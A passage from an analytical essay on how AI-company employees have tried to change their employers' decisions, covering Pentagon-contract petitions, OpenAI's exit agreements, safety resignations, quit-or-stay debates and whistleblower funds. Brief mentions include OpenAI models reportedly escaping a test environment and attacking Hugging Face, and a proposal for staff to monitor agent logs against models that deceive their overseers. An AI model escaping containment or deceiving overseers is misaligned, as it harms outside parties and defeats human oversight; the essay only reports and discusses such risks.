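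Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by late Thursday afternoon. The total soon passed 450. About half withheld their names from the public, though the organisers had checked that all were current employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By Monday morning the letter had 691 signatures from Google and 96 from OpenAI, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. The total eventually came close to 1,000.

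The signatories were a small share of each company's employees. The 691 at Alphabet were about 0.4% of its roughly 190,000 employees, less than a tenth of the share that signed the Maven petition. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so its 96 signatories were at least about 1%.

Government pressure changes the calculation that leaders make. In the inequality *F* + *rT* > *C*, the cost of conceding, *C*, used to be little more than the value of the contract. Now it also includes possible punishment:

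*C* = *V* + *pD*

Here *V* is the value of the contract, *p* is the chance that the government retaliates and *D* is the damage retaliation would do. Suppose a contract is worth $200 million, and staff protests and bad publicity would cost the company $300 million. Without a threat of retaliation, the company should give up the contract. If there is a 10% chance of retaliation that would cost $10 billion, *C* rises to $1.2 billion and the company should sign. The staff would need to do four times as much harm to make the company give up the contract.

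The letter was an attempt to lower *p*. The Pentagon could punish one company and buy from another, but it would have had more trouble punishing all of its main suppliers at once. The strategy could work only if every company refused, and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI signed an agreement on Friday evening, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

### What OpenAI signed and then changed

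Earlier that day, Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and set narrower limits than the list suggests.

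The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. This mostly repeats existing rules, though OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood when it signed. OpenAI also runs its own safety filters, involves staff with security clearances, and keeps its models on its own cloud. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself.

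The original wording on surveillance ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It did not cover information that anyone can buy. A data broker can sell the government a record of where a person's phone has been, and an AI model could combine such records into a detailed picture of that person's life.

OpenAI closed some of this gap within three days. Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called this a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with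 the Pentagon*). Staff got stronger wording on one of the letter's two limits, but OpenAI kept the contract staff had asked it to refuse.

Employees influenced the change. Altman explained it in a message to them, admitting that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) suggests that some of his public statements that weekend were also meant to calm his own staff. A research scientist at the company said publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, later resigned over it.

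But customers were angry at the same time. ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295% in a day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. OpenAI earned about $13 billion in 2025, mostly from ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) notes that an earlier Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. A contract of that size would not make up for losing 2% of OpenAI's revenue for a year. One day of uninstalls doesn't show that OpenAI was facing such a loss, but it gave Altman a good reason to act even if no employee had complained.

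The change was also easy to make because the Pentagon accepted it. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute had never been about mass surveillance. Altman had also claimed to support this limit before the contract existed, so the staff were asking him to write down something he said he already believed. It is therefore unclear whether they were decisive.

### How Google's staff lost

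At Google, employees had two months to prevent a contract, and some of them tried a more targeted approach than another mass petition. Turner, who led much of this effort, thought Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten people who were hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps even Jeff Dean alone. Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

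Turner criticised the Pentagon's demands in an internal DeepMind channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted to his message with a heart. He then recruited supporters by privately contacting people who had reacted. Within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to act. Turner also found several senior employees who signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

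On 9 March, Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government. According to a *New York Times* report from later that month, quoted by Turner, some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because they remembered that it had dropped Maven, and the brief added to their fear that it might back out again. Eight years later, the Maven protest was still making Google look like a risky supplier, which might have delayed a deal. That reputation also gave Google's leaders a reason to prove that their staff no longer decided such matters.

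Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March but has not disclosed what they said. He had prepared a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, and later sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" contract. Such assurances can weaken a protest even when managers believe them, because employees have little reason to risk their jobs over something they think won't happen.

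On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai in writing to refuse all classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They argued that Google cannot monitor what its models do on a classified network cut off from the internet. News of the signed contract came out the same day, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat.

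Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. Under them, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports legal experts' view that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to Bullock, Google must also remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military.

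The number of signatures rose to about 1,000 after the contract became public. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it to staff. In May the company's London employees made restoring the weapons pledge an aim of their union drive. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. Turner left the same month, and two more DeepMind employees followed in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that one of those two, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google did not seem able to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. There is no sign that Google has changed the contract.

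This looks like strong evidence against the idea that a few irreplaceable people can change a company's decision, but Google may never have faced a threat to resign from such a person. Turner would have expected a threat from Dean to produce at least one binding term, so he guesses that Dean did not make one. Dean left in August, more than three months after Google signed, and has not publicly linked his departure to the contract. A threat to resign could have affected the decision in April, when Google still had something to lose by signing.

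In 2026 Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. Reviewers can recognise that a drone project might involve weapons before Google agrees to it, but they have much less to review when a customer buys a general-purpose model for any lawful use and keeps the details classified.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the five main disputes. Staff numbers are for the whole company, and the figures for the 2026 cases are signature counts from around the time each company settled its terms.

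| | Google, Maven (2018) | Google, Nimbus (2021–24) | Microsoft (2025) | OpenAI (2026) | Google, Pentagon (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | $9 million, with hopes of $250 million a year | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon | Undisclosed, some services to one unit | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Managers' earlier view | Wanted it, but feared publicity | Committed by contract | Already banned mass surveillance | Said they shared staff's limits | Had dropped the weapons pledge |
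| Staff who signed | 4,000 (4.7%) | 90 (0.06%) | 1,500 (0.7%) | 96 (at least 1%) | 600 (0.3%) |
| Unity among staff | High | Low | Low | Fairly high | Fairly high, but many unaware |
| Press coverage | Heavy | Heavy only after the sit-ins | Heavy after the August leak | Heavy | Lighter |
| Government pressure to continue | Mild | Built into the contract | Little visible | Strong | Strong |
| Job market | Favoured staff | Weaker after layoffs | Weaker after layoffs | Strong for top researchers | Strong for top researchers, weaker for others |
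| Result | Contract not renewed | Contract kept | Some services ended | Surveillance wording improved | Contract signed |

The results best fit how much each company stood to lose by conceding. Google let a small contract expire, Microsoft ended part of its work for one customer, and OpenAI added terms that the Pentagon would accept. None of them gave up a large contract. In the two protests that failed, Google would have had to break an agreement or defy a government that had just punished a competitor.

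Managers' earlier views also matter. Microsoft could point to an existing rule, and Altman could point to a promise he had made the same week. Google in 2018 is the only case in which staff clearly made managers abandon something they wanted to keep.

Press coverage helped when it revealed a specific fact while the company could still change course. The Maven leak came a year before the contract ended, and the Guardian's article described recordings that Microsoft could investigate. Google's 2026 contract became public only after the company had signed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, was disappointed that it also attracted less outside criticism than OpenAI's.

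The job market's effect is harder to judge. Current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their position, and a researcher said automation was making protest even harder. But Microsoft made a concession in 2025, when it cut about 15,000 jobs, and Google refused to make one in 2026, when companies were competing fiercely for top AI researchers. These researchers may have had a lot of bargaining power that they didn't use.

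Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. If each of the six conditions besides contract value were either favourable or unfavourable, there would be 64 possible combinations. The cases also affect one another. Three of them happened at Google, whose managers had learned from the first, and the two disputes of 2026 were partly about the same letter. A sixth case, with a large contract and a highly united staff, could easily change the conclusions.

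### Why the Maven result did not last

The Maven victory lasted six years and eight months, a long time in the AI industry, if it ended when Google removed the weapons pledge. But the staff had won a decision about one contract and a policy that Google could rewrite at any time. The Intercept reported in 2018 that executives had not promised to give up other military contracts involving AI.

Meanwhile, the work became more valuable. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four companies to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, a thousand times the original value of Maven. By 2026 Google could also argue that its refusal would change little, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google and seven other companies in its classified-network agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*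 (2026).

The employees who had won the concession also became a smaller share of the company. Alphabet grew from 85,000 employees in early 2018 to about 190,000. Even if nobody had left, those who were there for Maven would now be only 45% of the staff, and many did leave. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left, says that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find others who agreed with them.

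Turner designed his 25-page proposal to avoid a similar quiet reversal. A review body would have advised on contracts in private. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the company would have had to disclose that in a yearly report to all AI employees. Google could have abolished the body only after giving notice and disclosing any rule violations it had not yet fixed.

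## Resigning, speaking out or staying

The best example of a small minority changing what an AI company does is from May 2024, when a handful of people got OpenAI to drop a policy within about a week. The policy restricted what employees could say about the company after they left. It became public after one departing employee risked most of his savings by refusing to accept it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

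Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to handle powerful AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and to keep the agreement itself secret. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

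The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

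William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, had planned to leave quietly until he received the same agreement. He writes that the company kept the terms secret from current employees, refused to negotiate, and downplayed the story when it started to come out. It changed course only after "significant internal and external pressure". Kokotajlo therefore had help from current staff, but he was one person in a company of more than 1,000, and his refusal helped start the process.

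The case passes the full test. OpenAI refused to negotiate the terms with departing employees and conceded only after the terms became public, and there is no sign that it has brought the threat back.

So few people were enough partly because OpenAI had little to lose by agreeing. If it had never cancelled anyone's shares, promising not to would lose it only the silence of its critics. Keeping the clause threatened everyone's pay, so capabilities staff who cared little about safety had as much reason to object as Kokotajlo did. If 1,000 employees each held $1 million of vested shares and saw a 3% chance of one day losing them for criticising the company, the clause would cost each of them $30,000 on average, or $30 million in total. Recruits would take that into account too.

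The documents were also hard to dispute. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a model needed another month of testing, but anyone can read a contract that threatens to take back earned pay. OpenAI could have defended a shorter safety test by citing competition from rivals such as Google, but it couldn't justify this clause that way, and Altman did not try to defend it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the restructuring

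Kokotajlo and Saunders then tried to turn the concession into a general rule. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, including four current employees who signed anonymously and made up less than 1% of its staff. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money.
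- They would create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.
- They would let staff criticise them openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

No frontier AI company appears to have adopted all four principles, though lawmakers later addressed some of the same issues in whistleblower statutes. The last principle would require a company to give up much more than OpenAI just had. A company that accepts this principle can't know in advance which secrets will come out, or who will decide that the other channels have failed.

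Former employees had more success in contesting OpenAI's restructuring, although they could not stop it themselves. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was already suing OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In April 2025, 12 former employees, again including Kokotajlo and Saunders, filed a brief in his case. They said OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's control as a selling point when recruiting. About ten former employees also joined Nobel laureates and law professors in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states and could go to court to block the plan.

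On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it made this decision after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general.

The former employees were at most one influence on the outcome. Both attorneys general had started looking into the plan in 2024, before either document existed, and OpenAI could not safely restructure without their agreement. But former employees could supply evidence that outsiders lacked, such as what managers had told recruits about the nonprofit. They could also speak freely because OpenAI had dropped its exit terms a year earlier. The October 2025 restructuring was a compromise. The nonprofit still appoints the directors, but the restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits that were in place when many of these employees joined.

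### What public resignations have changed

Most people who resign over safety do not ask for anything as specific as a contract change. In the week that Vox published its story, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. By August, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Those who left were roughly 1% of the company.

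OpenAI set up a board safety committee less than two weeks after Leike left. Altman sat on it at first but stepped down that September, when the committee gained the power to delay releases. The departures may well have hastened these changes, but they didn't bring back the team or its computing power, and OpenAI kept releasing products.

The departures also left the remaining safety staff with fewer allies. Saunders describes an earlier argument over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy from late 2023 that ranks the dangers of its models. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be "Critical", a rating that covers risks such as helping someone create a weapon that could kill millions. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for and won a commitment not to release models rated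 High or Critical unless the company could first reduce the risk.

A few people succeeded here by speaking up in an internal discussion, without press coverage. But the chief executive still had the final decision, and Saunders reports that many or all of those who spoke up had left by the time he wrote. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Nobody can show that those employees would have prevented the change, but they were the people most likely to object.

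Two resignations in February 2026 had even less visible effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving, so Anthropic had no specific demand to accept or reject. Zoë Hitzig gave clearer reasons for leaving OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay about the company's advertising plans and the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. But meeting her objection would have been expensive, because OpenAI was losing money and advertising was a new source of revenue.

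### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

A resignation in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these. Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He also urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested.

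paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's posts had received. Leike was far more senior, so rank doesn't explain the difference. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the public had become much readier to listen. OpenAI's models had recently broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and AI had produced a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert believes that nobody involved expected such a reaction, which means the next person to resign can't count on one.

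Colleagues who stayed strengthened Coxon's account. Fortune reports that two current employees publicly confirmed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. A company can dismiss a disgruntled former employee much more easily than someone it currently pays to study the problem.

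Politicians responded within days. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), one House Democrat said Congress should act "with urgency". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support one bill. In October he was due to testify before the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker had invited him and representatives of large AI companies. It is unclear whether his testimony affected the bills.

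Coxon's influence on Congress is also hard to separate from that of other events. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI's chief scientist had warned the day before that the world was unprepared. By early December Congress had passed none of the major AI bills. Earlier testimony had a similar record. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee about his concerns in September 2024. He and Kokotajlo had also publicly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed, but the governor vetoed it that month.

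Coxon was one of about 5,300 employees at Anthropic, or 0.02%, and his resignation changed less there than the attention it drew would suggest. Dario Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but according to paddo he then published a plan to keep building. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after the post. No earlier resignation was followed by as much. But a chief executive who calls for every company to slow down gives up nothing until someone arranges it, and Amodei had long said that he worried about the race.

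### Whether to speak out while still employed

Hubinger's reply bears on a dispute that began in 2025, when Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argued in a LessWrong post that safety staff who would prefer an international ban on superintelligence should say so publicly, even if they keep their jobs. They also wanted staff with influence to make sure nobody suffered for doing this. They wrote that outsiders should praise employees who speak out and be sceptical about the motives of those who join AI companies and stay silent.

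Their main reason was common knowledge. Governments will hesitate to negotiate a halt if they aren't sure experts want one, and experts inside the companies will hesitate to ask for one if they think they are alone. Bagiński and Buteau compared this to the Cold War, when American officials kept building warheads while making clear they would prefer both sides to have fewer. An employee could similarly say, "I will help my company compete until everyone stops, and I want everyone to stop."

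Several employees responded by stating their views. One who worked on capabilities at Anthropic wrote that a global halt of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and that he would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same. Nobody was collecting conditional pledges like this. Another, at OpenAI, said he felt good about making AI more capable but would support banning dangerous forms of superintelligence in advance.

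Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at DeepMind, disagreed with the advice. He had signed "Right to Warn" under his own name in 2024, so he did not oppose speaking out in general. But he thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy people whose cooperation he needed. He worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them on decisions they could influence, such as which training techniques to use, though he did not expect companies to fire anyone for making such a call. He also doubted that as many as 50 employees, out of thousands, would do so.

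Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book calling for a global ban, replied that far fewer could matter. He thought even 12 respected people at one company would change what their colleagues felt able to say, which could eventually make it easier for the company's leaders to say the same things. Twelve people would be about 0.2% of a company the size of Anthropic. Elected officials had told Soares they noticed that AI companies talk about risk but never ask governments to stop them. He thought researchers should leave if their company let them give interviews only on condition that they never said a halt would be better, and that they should give this condition as their reason.

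Nanda and Soares partly agreed on method. Nanda said that to change a company's culture, he would write an internal memo, circulate it widely and collect the most convincing examples of dangerous behaviour by current models. Soares agreed that this was probably even better for researchers without a public profile. They still disagreed about interviews and podcasts, where Soares thought that cheerful technical talk misled the public about how safe the researchers felt.

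A third participant, apparently Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said he had once agreed with Nanda. He had since concluded that fear of bad publicity is a kind of herd behaviour, in which almost everyone watches what others worry about and few act on their own judgment. Staff who stay quiet to keep their influence then help maintain the taboo. He recalled a time at OpenAI when he hardly cared whether he kept his job but was still afraid of doing something that might get him fired. This resembles Kuran's account of people who hide their views, except that the punishment may be mostly imaginary.

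As evidence, Ngo pointed to Washington, where he thought years of quiet persuasion had mattered little once ChatGPT changed the debate. Another commenter objected that this change showed the power of a striking product, not of a few brave people.

Events in 2026 support parts of both positions. Hubinger's comment reached a huge audience, so current employees can attract attention when they speak out. He said much the same thing as Coxon without resigning, which suggests that employees, at least at Anthropic, may fear speaking out more than the risk warrants. But his comment reached so many people because a colleague had just resigned. Nanda's preferred route also fared badly at his own company, where Turner's internal campaign against the Pentagon contract failed. However, Google had much more at stake in military work than in a choice between two training techniques.

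### Ten people on the inside

Staff might be able to introduce some safety measures without changing anybody's mind. In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, imagined a company whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take seriously the danger that their models will deceive them. The roughly ten employees who do take it seriously have little political capital. But in a company that lets people start their own projects, they could put some protections in place themselves, as long as managers found it easier to let them continue than to fire them.

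These ten would choose measures for which *C*, the cost of conceding in the inequality *F* + *rT* > *C*, is close to zero, instead of trying to raise the cost of refusing. One candidate is software that checks the records of what AI agents have done inside the company, which would slow nobody down because it runs after the agents have acted.

People with experience of large AI companies thought this was too hopeful. One replied that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unchanged, because even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. He accepted that checking records afterwards might be feasible.

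They also disagreed about how much computing power the ten employees would get. If the company had 1,000 researchers, ten would be 1% of them, so 1% of its computing power might seem fair. Shlegeris had assumed 3%, because he expected some of their projects to appeal to other teams. A sceptic suggested 0.3%, arguing that managers who thought the work valuable would already be doing it, but still thought that much would allow useful research. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, these guesses range from $30 million to $300 million. Another critic noted that 3% was probably more than OpenAI's Superalignment team ever received, even though the company had publicly promised it computing power and two well-known scientists led it.

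The critics did agree that it would matter who the ten were. Ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, while ten who knew the company's systems and could get favours from other teams might achieve quite a lot. But once such a measure gets in the way of a release, managers can cancel it as easily as they ignored it.

### The quit-or-stay dispute of November 2026

After Coxon's resignation, more people asked why anyone who shared his fears still worked at an AI company. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, had already argued that even supposedly good companies could cause conflict or concentrate too much power in a few hands. In early November, Scott Alexander answered such calls in a LessWrong post, "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

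Mowshowitz quotes Alexander using the term for three demands. Companies that take AI risk seriously should stop even if their rivals carry on. Their safety-minded employees should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, even if they think their employer is better than the others. Countries should restrict AI without waiting for other countries.

In reply, Alexander says he wants people to work for a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he expects it to fail. The world will then be on Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety try to stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe before others catch up. He thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives follow Plan C. If every worried employee has quit by then, only unworried people will be left to make decisions at those companies during the most dangerous stage. He therefore thinks that calls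 to quit damage Plan C and, at best, slightly improve the odds of Plan A.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander with an economic argument. He argues that a company can afford extra monitoring or a delayed release only if it has a lead and some market power, so if the leading companies paused, the decisions would pass to companies less able to afford caution. Decker's post carried an advertisement for Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, though he says his views are independent of it.

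Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail and that someone should prepare for this. But he thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously draw attention to the danger, and that moderate versions of SURA may help Plan C. If Coxon's departure made regulators more watchful, for example, it may have made every company's next release a little safer. He also rejects the choice between the two plans, because some people can leave and campaign while others stay.

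Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops capabilities research on its own terms, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if nobody else stops. Employees would be asking the company to give up far less. The 40 training staff in the earlier example, whose walkout set the company back as much as eight weeks, could plausibly win a four-week trial pause. But the company would still have to judge when its rivals had failed to respond, and Irving thinks companies are bad at acting on such ambiguous evidence. A conditional promise therefore isn't always easier to obtain than a simple pause.

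Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the nationalist argument that America must build powerful AI before its enemies do. Plan C's tone is gentler, but in both cases people decide that they should race because they are the good side. If every group that believes this acts on it, they all race. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He conceded that those companies might fail to agree to pause.

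This part of the argument concerns companies and countries more than employees, for whom the answer depends a good deal on the job. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that if a worried person turns down a safety position, someone equally skilled and less worried will take it. He advises people to accept the job, say in advance what would make them resign, and leave with colleagues if the company does it. But if an equally skilled replacement is always available, a threat to resign can hurt the company only through publicity, and most resignations get far less of that than Coxon's did.

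Capabilities staff have a weaker ethical case for staying, because every month they stay they help to build the technology they fear. Their tactical case is stronger, because only current employees can take part in a stoppage. Coxon gave up that chance in order to warn the public.

Some people have suggested that employees stay but refuse to do capabilities work. A commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, a discussion from September 2026, guesses that most companies would not fire someone for this, since they would rather have a less useful employee than a martyr. The employee would probably lose influence and feel uncomfortable at work. A company could easily work around one engineer who did this, but if the whole pretraining team did it, it would be an open version of the research strikes that DeepMind's union has considered.

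## What effective altruists can add, and what their support costs

An employee who refuses capabilities work, joins a walkout or talks to a journalist may lose a job, a large amount of stock and sometimes the right to stay in the country. Effective altruists could take on some of that risk. They have money and contacts at many possible employers, and a lot of safety staff care what they think.

Suppose an engineer with $3 million of unvested shares is deciding whether to sign a public demand. Let *p* be the chance that the company dismisses her, *U* the value of the shares she would lose, *W* the wages she would miss while looking for work, *A* her legal fees, and *S* the amount supporters would pay her. Her expected loss is

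*p*(*U* + *W* + *A* − *S*).

If *p* is 10%, *W* is $400,000 and *A* is $110,000, she expects to lose $351,000 without support. A fund that paid her lawyers and half of her missed wages would reduce this to $320,000, which is unlikely to change her mind. If supporters instead helped her find enough co-signers to bring *p* down to 1%, her expected loss would be about $35,000.

By contrast, a fund could cover the whole loss of a contractor who tests models and owns no shares, if he gave up $60,000 in wages and faced the same legal fees. Money therefore makes the most difference to people whose departure would delay a model least. Researchers with valuable shares need colleagues to leave with them more than they need money.

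People outside the AI companies already help employees find others to act with. Outsiders organised "We Will Not Be Divided", and Allwork.Space names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, as supporters of "Pacing the Frontier". Neither petition asked anyone to stop work, but an organiser who can check hundreds of signatures and keep names secret could do the same for a riskier pledge.

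Approval from other effective altruists is free, and may matter more than money to safety staff whose friends and future employers belong to the movement. It matters much less to an engineer who has never met an effective altruist. Effective altruists also disagree about what to approve of. Scott Alexander defends safety-minded people who stay at AI companies and Mowshowitz defends those who leave, so an employee can find a respected writer to support either choice.

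### Lawyers and whistleblower funds

Help for people who report wrongdoing is the best developed kind of support. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit with no more than ten employees, advises insiders at frontier AI companies. One of its services, described in *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, lets employees anonymously ask independent experts a question without disclosing confidential information. For example, an engineer can find out whether a test result is dangerous before she accuses anyone.

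In *Get help with your legal fees*, AIWI compares three organisations that give grants to whistleblowers and free legal advice:

- LASST, founded in 2024 by the litigator Tyler Whitmer, specialises in AI safety. It pays legal costs in the United States and nothing else.
- Psst.org works worldwide and can also pay for living expenses during a case, security, mental health care and a career change. It can match workers who have reported similar concerns so that they can disclose them together.
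- The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers in several industries since 2017 and covers much the same costs as Psst.org, though not living expenses over the long term.

According to AIWI, legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, and whistleblowers' incomes are 7–10% lower on average afterwards. AIWI's *LASST* adds that whistleblowers don't have to prove financial need, but that the fund prefers to pay after they incur an expense. The fund may no longer operate. AIWI last updated its comparison in November 2025, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, modified in April 2026, has the status "inactive".

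Even if all three funds are open, they leave large gaps. They support people who disclose information in the public interest, and someone dismissed for joining a walkout may not have disclosed anything. None of them lists help with visas. American regulators pay some whistleblowers 10–30% of the money they recover, but only if a company has broken the law, so someone who reported a reckless but legal release would receive nothing.

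These funds also couldn't have replaced the OpenAI shares that Daniel Kokotajlo risked, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth. But a fund could have paid a lawyer to tell him whether OpenAI was likely to win in court, which might have helped him a great deal.

### How much money there is

The amounts that go to employees are small compared with what donors spend on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave out $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it for work on AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). It expected to distribute $10–20 million in the main part of its 2026 round (*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*). SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, which lists organisations that could use more money, gives a figure of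 $300,000 for Whistleblower Netzwerk, the German charity that hosts AIWI.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a much larger funder than the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research alone runs on a $36 million grant from it. Stan estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says that it depends on two stock-market listings. That would be more than a thousand times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI work in 2025, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, money will soon stop limiting support for employees.

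### Fifty dismissed researchers

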